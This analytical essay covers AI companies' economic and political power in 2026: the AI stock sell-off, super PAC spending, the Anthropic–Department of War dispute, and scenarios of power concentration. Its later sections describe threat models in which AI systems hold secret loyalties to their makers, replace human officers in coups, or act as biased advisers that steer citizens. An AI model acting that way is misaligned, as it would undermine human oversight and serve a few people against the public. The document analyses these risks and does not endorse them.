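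Part of this risk materialised in the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres.

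These losses were large, but they did not cause a wider crisis. Falling share prices make shareholders poorer, whereas unpaid debts can bankrupt lenders. After 2000 the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value, but the United States had only a mild recession. The mortgage losses of 2008 did far more damage because banks had borrowed heavily to hold mortgages. The autumn share price falls are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a large AI developer defaulted.

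### Who would gain from a bust

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that an AI bust like those of the nineteenth-century railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first (*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, 2026).

A bust could leave AI infrastructure with fewer owners, as happened with American railroads. About a quarter of the railroads went bankrupt in each of the busts that began in 1873 and 1893. Financiers such as J. P. Morgan then reorganised many of the failed lines, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track. Google and Microsoft, whose older businesses are very profitable, could similarly buy data centres from smaller companies that run out of money.

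The internet bust is a weaker precedent for his argument. The Globe and Mail lists Cisco, Intel, Lucent and Nokia among the giants of that boom, and calculates that investors in the group lost 60 percent over the next ten years. Newcomers benefited from the cheap fibre-optic cable that failed companies left behind. Dominant firms can therefore lose in a bust, particularly if they borrowed heavily to build.

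Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that an AI bust is unlikely to spread benefits in this way, because the conditions that spread them in earlier cycles are absent. It suggests that open-weight models could be the useful asset left behind. They would outlast the chips, since a downloaded model does not wear out. Railroad track and fibre last for decades, while an AI chip can become uneconomic within several years, so newcomers would have to buy and use the chips quickly.

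American merger rules might not stop a hyperscaler from buying a failing competitor. If Google bought CoreWeave, the largest owner of AI chips outside the five hyperscalers, the HHI for chip ownership would rise by about 213 points, to between 1,480 and 1,570. That is below the 1,800 at which the authorities presume harm. A separate presumption applies only to shares above 30 percent, and Google's would be just over 29 percent. The authorities could still object by defining the market more narrowly, for example as rented AI compute. But American law makes allowances for buying a failing company when no other acceptable buyer exists, which is common in a bust.

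If a cloud company took over a developer instead, the index would hardly change, because developers own so few chips. But the deal would remove an independent customer that now uses competition between cloud companies to bargain for better terms. A government bailout could have a similar effect by keeping today's leaders in place. Scherer argues in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* that the case for a bailout has no merit.

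Wheeler's prediction is therefore most convincing for a bust that ruins developers and small cloud companies but spares the giants' older businesses. In a deeper slump, the giants would have less cash and more trouble with their own debts. Many of the machines might then go to the lenders that held them as collateral, and those lenders would need to find someone able to run them.

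## How owners influence governments, and how governments push back

Owners who wanted a bailout or wanted to avoid new rules would need officials to take their side. They can spend money on elections, lobby the winners, meet them in person, or use the media they own to sway voters. They can also sell a government something it can't easily replace. Governments have powers over these companies too, and in 2026 the United States used some of those powers against one of its leading AI developers.

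### Election spending in 2026

In American elections, a super PAC may spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as it doesn't coordinate with them. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, gets much of its money from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), such groups want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a competing network, Public First, which supports candidates who favour regulation, though some rivals dismiss Anthropic's campaigning on safety as marketing. Meta set aside $65 million for its own groups, which concentrated on state elections, starting in Texas and Illinois.

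The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, was a candidate. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the super PACs' spending for The Intercept. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries across the country, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

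Bores lost to Lasher. Leading the Future, which had money linked to OpenAI, had opposed Bores, and Public First, which had money from Anthropic, had supported him. It is hard to say how much the spending affected the result, because Lasher also had the support of Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

The networks were more cautious in the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

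Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI groups' largest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though as a rival it had good reason to say so.

Other totals combine AI and cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. Candidates the two industries supported had lost nine of them, and $74.7 million of the $103 million spent on those races had gone to the losing side. Cryptocurrency groups accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million in the title, leaving roughly $80 million for AI.

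Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political spending network, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. A donor who gives a little money to many safe candidates will have a high success rate even if the money changes nothing.

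Measuring influence on results requires comparing similar races with and without the money. Kalla and Broockman did this in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), which combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect on voters' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. They found larger effects in primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. That fits the 2026 results, although a single primary is weak evidence.

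Spending can also influence politicians it doesn't target. A legislator who watched the networks spend $21.3 million on one seat may decide not to propose an AI bill. White thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress comes from this fear, and that their losses have reduced it. We can't tell from election results how many bills went unwritten. AI companies could also spend more after a bad year, since $80 million is less than 1 percent of what Anthropic alone spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

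### Lobbying and personal access

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Much of the industry's effort went into stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what it wanted. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the companies still had reason to spend on the midterms.

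The same month, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed Bores's bill, but only after changes that lowered the fines and brought it closer to a milder California law. These changes are better evidence of influence than an election result, because they moved the bill in the direction the companies wanted. But we can't tell how much they were due to lobbying and how much to the governor's own opinions.

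Some owners can speak to the president directly. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company said the government had promised to grant the licences. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much more powerful chip, the H200, if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The timing suggests that Huang's access mattered. But officials also had their own argument, that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and they made Nvidia pay for the permission.

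An owner's access to government can end quickly. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024 and then led a White House effort to shrink the federal government. By June 2025 they had fallen out, and Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the Dragon spacecraft, which carries American astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Musk's donations had not protected his companies from Trump's threat, but Trump could not easily have cancelled the contracts because the government had no good replacement for Dragon.

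### What people read and watch

Several owners of AI infrastructure also own media. Musk controls the social network X, and Zuckerberg controls Facebook and Instagram. Bezos owns the Washington Post. Larry Ellison's family controls Paramount, which owns CBS News, and Oracle has a stake in TikTok's American business.

Experiments seem to disagree about how much political influence owners gain from controlling feed algorithms. During the 2020 election, Guess and colleagues switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the company's ranking algorithm to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Three months of this changed what people saw but had no measurable effect on their political attitudes (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Gauthier and colleagues ran a similar experiment on X (*The political effects of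 X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Turning the algorithm off also had little effect, but turning it on for people who had not been using it made their opinions more conservative.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. If so, experiments that only switch an algorithm off will understate its influence. Neither experiment shows that an owner intended the effect.

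A small change to a chatbot can reach every user at once. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot on X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so strange. A slight bias on one political subject would have been much harder to notice.

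### Saline Township and the projects that failed

Local governments have often had to deal with these companies over land. Saline Township is a farming community of about 2,300 people in Michigan. In September 2025 its board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning farmland for a data centre that the developer Related Digital wanted to build for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township had little money for a long lawsuit, and the following month it settled.

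The settlement allowed the project to proceed if the developer paid about $14 million towards fire services, farmland preservation and community projects. In December the state's utility regulator approved contracts to supply the site with about 1.4 gigawatts of power, without the full hearing opponents had requested. Construction went ahead, although the elected board had voted against the project and never reversed its vote on the merits.

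Any developer could have brought the same lawsuit under Michigan's zoning law, so the case isn't evidence that AI companies have a special power. But it does show how money can decide a dispute without bribery or campaign donations, because only the developer could afford to lose in court.

Larger places have pushed back more successfully. Google withdrew a data centre proposal in Indianapolis in September 2025, just before the city council was due to vote on it. Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, the next month. In December the council of Chandler, Arizona, unanimously rejected a data centre even though Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator, had lobbied for it and warned that the federal government would soon take such decisions away from cities. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), opposition to data centres went on to shape important races in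 those elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress.

Stopping a project does not necessarily prevent the company from building elsewhere. Microsoft said it would look for another site in the same region. When Tucson refused to annex land for a data centre in August 2025, the developer went on with the project outside the city. Widespread refusals would raise the cost of building, which could help companies that already have sites with power connections. Local opposition therefore limits where owners build but does little to limit how much they own.

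### The leverage of a supplier

A government that depends on a private service gives its supplier leverage. The supplier can refuse to continue, limit what the government may do with the service, or raise the price. If it threatens to leave at once, the most a customer should be willing to pay to keep it is roughly:

leverage = *S* + *L* × *T*

Here *S* is the cost of moving to another supplier, *L* is the loss per day without the service, and *T* is the number of days the move takes. Suppose moving would cost a ministry $15 million and take 180 days, and the ministry loses $200,000 per day without service. The supplier's leverage is then $15 million plus $36 million, or $51 million. If the contract requires 180 days' notice, the ministry can move before the service ends, and the leverage falls to $15 million. Even without notice, a second supplier that could take over in five days would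 reduce the leverage to $16 million.

All three kinds of leverage have appeared in practice. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The Dutch public works agency went to court when Broadcom changed the price and terms of software the agency relied on. In 2025 a judge ordered Broadcom to support the agency for up to two years while it moved to an alternative.

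The Dutch ruling works like a notice period in the formula by giving the customer time to leave. Ukraine had no comparable option in the middle of a war, when the loss from a refusal also can't be measured in money. The Israeli unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon, so Microsoft's refusal may have made the surveillance less convenient without ending it.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

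An important test of a supplier's leverage over government began with two restrictions in a defence contract with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies have used the company's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets without a human decision.

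That autumn the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) details what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. Dario Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

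On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He also gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Department of War and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On 4 March his under secretary, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here."

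Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | Washington appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
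| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld it by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the department was free to choose another supplier but had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks was a matter for the president and the Secretary of War (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

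The judges also disagreed about what Anthropic could do to a military customer. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that the company cannot see the department's requests, or alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. On that evidence, the two restrictions were only written terms. The majority in Washington replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Both points are correct, because a developer that hands over a finished model has little leverage over today's operations but has more each time its customer needs a better model.

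Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its interpretation even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

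### Who had power over whom

Hegseth presented the dispute as a case of private power, saying Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, made a more careful version of the argument in response to Lin's ruling. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it may not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike a president, the people who run Anthropic do not answer to voters.

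The argument is strongest where a government has no alternative, because a company's refusal is much weaker than a veto when its competitors are willing to agree. Here the department had several alternatives. It had signed agreements of the same size with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and OpenAI announced a new deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic.

The government had more power, though this came more from the threat to Anthropic's other business than from the contract. The agreement was worth $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on dealing with contractors threatened far more. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and the company warned the court that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*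 (2026) calls the designation unprecedented.

But the government did not get what it asked for, because Anthropic kept both restrictions. An injunction suspended the broadest measures within a month, and the company's revenue kept growing fast. In April senior White House officials were discussing cooperation with Amodei on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it, which shows that a government can want to punish a company and still want its best model. Neither side could make the other give in, though refusing hurt both. On balance, the case is better evidence of the state's power over a developer than of the reverse.

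The precedent could matter more than the outcome for Anthropic. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument in asking for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the range of conduct that counts as a risk and adds to contractors' uncertainty.

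Competition among suppliers protects a government from any one company's refusal, but for the same reason it makes refusal a poor safeguard against government abuse. Suppose four suppliers each have an 80 percent chance of refusing an abusive request, and decide independently. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 percent. If the government punishes an early refusal, later suppliers become more likely to agree, which raises the chance further.

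### What a government can do to an owner

Procurement lets a government set rules without passing a law. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. A company can avoid such a rule by giving up the government's business, at least if the government doesn't interfere with the company's other customers.

Export licences reach further, because they also cover sales between private companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the latest example in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November, American rules have required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries without importing any. The owner of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, may now need an American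 licence for the chips it uses to serve a Chinese customer.

The rule gives the American government more control over who can use compute, but it could also strengthen the largest American owners. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips. Moonshot makes the best open-weight model. If such models fell further behind, customers would have weaker alternatives when an American company raised its prices.

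Emergency powers are the most forceful tools, but their legal reach is the least certain. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them first. No court has decided whether it also lets the president make a developer remove restrictions from a model. In 1952, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back.

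Criminal prosecution threatens owners personally in a way that fining their companies does not. French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris in February 2026 and summoned Musk for questioning, though they can do little to him while he stays in the United States. Even a government with full legal power over an owner may decide that it depends on him too much to use that power. In South Korea, a court sent Lee Jae-yong, the head of Samsung, back to prison for bribery in January 2021. The government paroled him that August and pardoned him a year later, saying that he was needed for the economy.

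### When owners and a government want the same thing

In the disputes so far, owners and governments have restrained each other. Anthropic refused to help with some kinds of surveillance, and officials accused it of trying to overrule an elected government. If the owners and the government agreed, neither would object, and citizens would have to rely on courts, elections, journalists and employees on both sides to restrain them.

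The American government and the owners have already become closer in some ways. Trump announced Stargate, a plan for data centres costing up to $500 billion, at the White House in January 2025 with Altman and Ellison beside him. In August the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. It also receives a quarter of the revenue from some of Nvidia's chips, which gives it a financial reason to approve more sales even if its security officials advise against them. The danger is that officials who should be supervising a company come to share its interests, though none of this is an outright seizure of power, and governments have long supported industries they consider important.

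An alliance with a company can also extend a government's reach into other countries that rely on that company. After Trump imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, the prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative. A foreign government that runs its hospitals or tax system on American AI has to consider both what the supplier wants and what Washington could order the supplier to do.

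A developer that has seen a competitor lose contracts may agree to government demands it dislikes, and its silence would look like support from the outside. Anthropic's dispute took place in public, with emails and testimony that a judge could examine, but outsiders would not know about a dispute that ended with the company quietly agreeing.

### The railroads

In an article for Prospect (November 2026), Ethan Zuckerman, a media and technology scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, compares AI companies with the railroads of the Gilded Age. That period of rapid growth and open corruption followed the American Civil War. The railroads were the largest companies of their time, and farmers and merchants could not sell their goods without them.

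Several of the ways AI infrastructure owners influence governments resemble those the railroads used. The railroads gave free travel to legislators, judges and newspaper editors. Oakes Ames, a congressman, sold other members cheap shares in Crédit Mobilier, a company through which insiders profited from building the Union Pacific line. Congress also gave the railroads about 130 million acres of public land. Today's owners benefit from tax exemptions for data centres in many states, though they have to disclose much more of their lobbying than Ames did.

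Railroad owners also allied with the government. In 1894 workers at the Pullman company, which made railway carriages, went on strike, and railroad workers across the country refused to handle its trains. The owners did not have to overcome the federal government, because the attorney general, Richard Olney, was already on their side. He was a former railroad lawyer and was still paid by one of the companies. Olney obtained a court order against the strike, and President Grover Cleveland sent troops to Chicago over the objections of the governor of Illinois.

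The railroads' political power proved temporary, but democratic government took decades to regulate them effectively. Newspapers exposed the Crédit Mobilier scandal in 1872, and Congress created a commission to regulate rates in 1887. The railroads won most of the early court cases against the commission, which gained the power to set maximum rates only in 1906, 34 years after the scandal.

That timetable is the first reason to doubt that the comparison is reassuring. Railroad technology changed slowly enough for the law to catch up, whereas the best AI models are ordinary a year later. The railroads also employed hundreds of thousands of people, who could strike, organise and vote. An AI company needs few workers for its size, and its product could reduce the bargaining power of workers elsewhere.

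In other ways the railroads had more power than today's AI companies. A farmer with only one line near his land had to pay what the railroad charged, while most customers of an AI company can switch to a competitor or to an open-weight model that is a few months behind. Data centres are fixed in place, like railroad track, so governments can tax them, inspect them and cut off their electricity. The models that run in them are much easier to move, and a company facing strict rules in one country can often serve customers there from another.

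## Whether a small group could gain lasting control

The best argument that a small group could gain lasting control is that AI could end its dependence on other people. Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and carry weapons, and companies have needed employees and customers. People can bargain with anyone who needs them, so even dictators have had reasons to keep much of the population fed, educated and fairly willing to obey.

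*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces much of modern government to states' dependence on their people's work and cooperation. States had a reason to build schools when they needed skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they needed motivated armies. Even collecting taxes and keeping order depend mostly on voluntary compliance.

Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building, but lawmakers still met and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. A commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not obeyed. A military machine built to obey the president would have carried out the order and prevented the vote.

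### Who pays for the state

A government could come to depend less on workers for tax revenue. Suppose national income is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to the owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent. AI then doubles national income but cuts workers' share from 60 percent to 10 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
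| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 8 | 36 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 42 |
| Labour's share of revenue | 69% | 14% |

The government has 62 percent more to spend, although wages have fallen by two-thirds. At the start, a policy that ruined most workers would also have ruined the treasury. Now the government could lose all its tax revenue from wages and still collect more than it did at the start.

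For any tax rates, labour's share of revenue is:

share = *t*ₗ*s* / (*t*ₗ*s* + *t*ₖ(1 − *s*))

Here *s* is labour's share of national income, *t*ₗ is the tax rate on wages and *t*ₖ is the tax rate on capital income. The formula does not include total income, so growth alone doesn't weaken the workers' position. At the rates in the example, workers still supply half the tax revenue when their share of income is 40 percent.

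Labour's share of American output has been around 60 percent for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. *Extreme power concentration*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at about 55 percent now. A fall to 10 percent would be unprecedented in the United States, and such a scenario assumes that AI can do most paid work, including physical work.

Such a fall need not make workers poor. Their pay after tax drops from 42 to 14 in the example, but the government could make up the difference and still fund everything it did before by raising the tax on capital to 27 percent. Workers would then get two-thirds of their income from the government, which could cut the payments at any time. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by making people dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

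The example leaves out the capital that many workers own through houses and pension funds. If workers owned most capital, they would remain the main source of revenue. The example also understates the power workers have today, since a general strike would stop most capital from earning anything. It also leaves out how concentrated ownership is. If five companies earned half of all capital income after the change, they would pay 18 of the 42, or 43 percent of revenue, and the government would have a strong reason to keep them happy.

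The closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Many of these states are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Haber and Menaldo (2011) compared each country with its own past and found that oil and mineral wealth had generally not made countries less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that oil did begin to keep dictatorships in place after the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and received much more of the money. If they are right, oil money did the most political harm once rulers received it directly.

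### Disempowerment without a plan

*Gradual Disempowerment* applies the same reasoning to the economy and culture. People influence these systems openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems cannot work without human labour and thought. The paper argues that as AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose the second kind of influence and find the first harder to use.

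A small group could gain lasting control without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to a faster competitor, and a government that relies on human administrators and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Changes in one part of society then weaken others. A company that profits from replacing workers can lobby for rules that let it replace more of them, while the voters who might object get more of their news and advice from AI.

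Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably but decide very little, and extreme ones in which people cannot afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. They consider even the comfortable outcome an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct its own resources.

However, the paper does not predict rule by a few people. It notes that much of the debate concerns that outcome, and raises the possibility that power might effectively pass to AI systems instead. Owners who must hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors are also losing control. Critics of concentrated ownership can use the paper's account of how the public loses its leverage, but they have to explain separately why the owners would keep theirs.

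Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the paper includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who feel threatened organise, and their expectations can change events before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. Local campaigns against data centres are an early example of such resistance.

This is a good objection to the idea that the change would be smooth and meet no resistance. It is less reassuring about the outcome, because Jedlička expects serious social conflict and doesn't show that the public would win. Much depends on whether workers resist while employers still need them, because they will lose the option to strike once AI does their jobs.

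### Power grabs

Rose Hadshar works at Forethought, which researches how society could handle very advanced AI. Her *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes three routes by which a few people could come to make all the important decisions: power grabs, economic forces and interference with what people know. Each could make the others easier. For example, a group that had seized a government could enrich itself and control information. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar notes that her account is not a consensus view.

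Hadshar had earlier examined power grabs with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report names three risk factors:

- AI systems in the army or civil service could be loyal to a particular leader instead of to the law.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties to someone involved in making them, which others would find hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

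All three reduce the number of people whose help a plotter needs. Suppose a coup requires 20 officers and each has a 90 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If machines replace all but three of them, the chance that the remaining three cooperate is 73 percent.

Officers don't decide independently whether to join a coup. The LessWrong post cites research that treats coups as coordination games, in which people join if they expect others to join. A plot can therefore win over nearly everyone quickly if it seems likely to succeed, or collapse just as quickly if it seems doomed. This makes human refusal a less dependable safeguard than it would be if officers decided independently, though AI would still weaken it.

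Hadshar acknowledges that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. This record is only moderately reassuring, because nobody has yet attempted a coup with a loyal AI workforce. But it does mean that a lot would have to go wrong first. An army would have to give AI systems control of weapons or other essential functions, and inspectors would have to miss or accept that those systems were loyal to the wrong people. Using systems from several competing developers would make it harder for one developer to subvert all of them. A plotter who feared that the AI might turn on him would also have a reason not to try.

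### Economic forces

A company could also gain power without breaking the law, by becoming so rich that governments could not risk opposing it. In the most extreme case, it would outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company earns 1 percent of the world's income and doubles its income every year while everyone else's grows by 3 percent. It would earn as much as everyone else combined after about seven years, and 99 percent of the world's income after about 14. According to Hadshar, no company earns even 1 percent today.

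The usual reply is that competition would limit a company growing that fast. It would need chips, energy and land from others, who could raise their prices and take much of the gain. Competitors would copy its products, as developers of open-weight models have done within months. Hadshar agrees that there are many complications and thinks the company would probably need privileged access to the most powerful technology in the world.

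A small group might gain a lasting advantage from AI that does AI research, with each generation helping to build a better one. The faster progress became, the further behind a short delay would leave competitors. If progress became ten times as fast, a developer three months behind would be missing advances that now take two and a half years. Competitors might still catch up if the speed-up was brief or reached all developers at about the same time.

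Competition between companies doesn't protect the public's bargaining power, though. As the LessWrong post points out, cloud companies, chip makers and software firms may fight over the profits from automation, but all of these profits go to owners of capital. Ten evenly matched AI companies could together make most workers unnecessary, and the public would then lose its leverage even though no single company ruled.

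The public would still have votes, and voters could tax the companies, break them up or take them over. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet politicians in most democracies court them because they vote. This is good evidence that votes would still give the public some power. But retired people's votes also depend on workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation keeps elections honest, so their influence doesn't show what would happen if machines did those jobs.

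Hadshar thinks elections might continue but matter less, because a lot could change between votes, and lobbying and misinformation could distort the votes themselves. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, she described a world in which a handful of people control the important political decisions without holding any formal title. Qureshi, who interviewed her, summarises her view that such gradual changes could have as much effect as a coup, partly because checks and balances developed for events that move at human speed.

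Elections still constrain the companies, as their losses in the 2026 midterms suggest. Voters can use elections to limit the companies' power while politicians still need people as workers and taxpayers as well as voters. The right to vote is therefore a better safeguard against a small group that gains control slowly than against one that does so in less than a single term of office.

### Distorted information

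People can only resist a danger they know about, and Hadshar lists several ways AI could keep them from recognising it. Companies and governments may keep their best systems secret, and events may move too fast for anyone without those systems to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour their makers. Those with the best AI may also run persuasion campaigns tailored to each legislator. Hadshar calls keeping people from recognising the danger the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would be enough without the others.

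In her fictional scenario, two leading AI companies want to merge. Citizens ask their AI advisers whether the merger is wise, and the advisers, most of them made by those companies, argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. Access to AI doesn't help these citizens, because both companies' advisers have the same bias.

Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, expects that AI could instead help citizens hold politicians to account. They could use it to check a politician's statements against the evidence and against earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepts that AI has become a crucial tool of repression in dictatorships. But it argues that AI also helps activists organise, and that autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption.

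Both effects are real, and which is larger probably depends on who supplies the AI. A newspaper that can ask models from five competing developers, and an open-weight model on its own machines, has a fair chance of noticing that one is biased, but people in a country where everyone uses one supplier do not. Wide access also helps less against persuasion than it does with fact-checking, because an owner with thousands of times as much compute can tailor far more messages. The LessWrong post cites a UK government study in which AI was already more persuasive than expert canvassers, though persuading someone in a conversation is much easier than hiding a seizure of power from a whole country.

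### Why such rule might last

Past tyrannies have ended through revolts, coups, military defeat or the ruler's death. Hadshar argues that AI could remove each of these ways for a tyranny to end. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did the work and the policing. AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after he died, and a government that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemy to defeat it.

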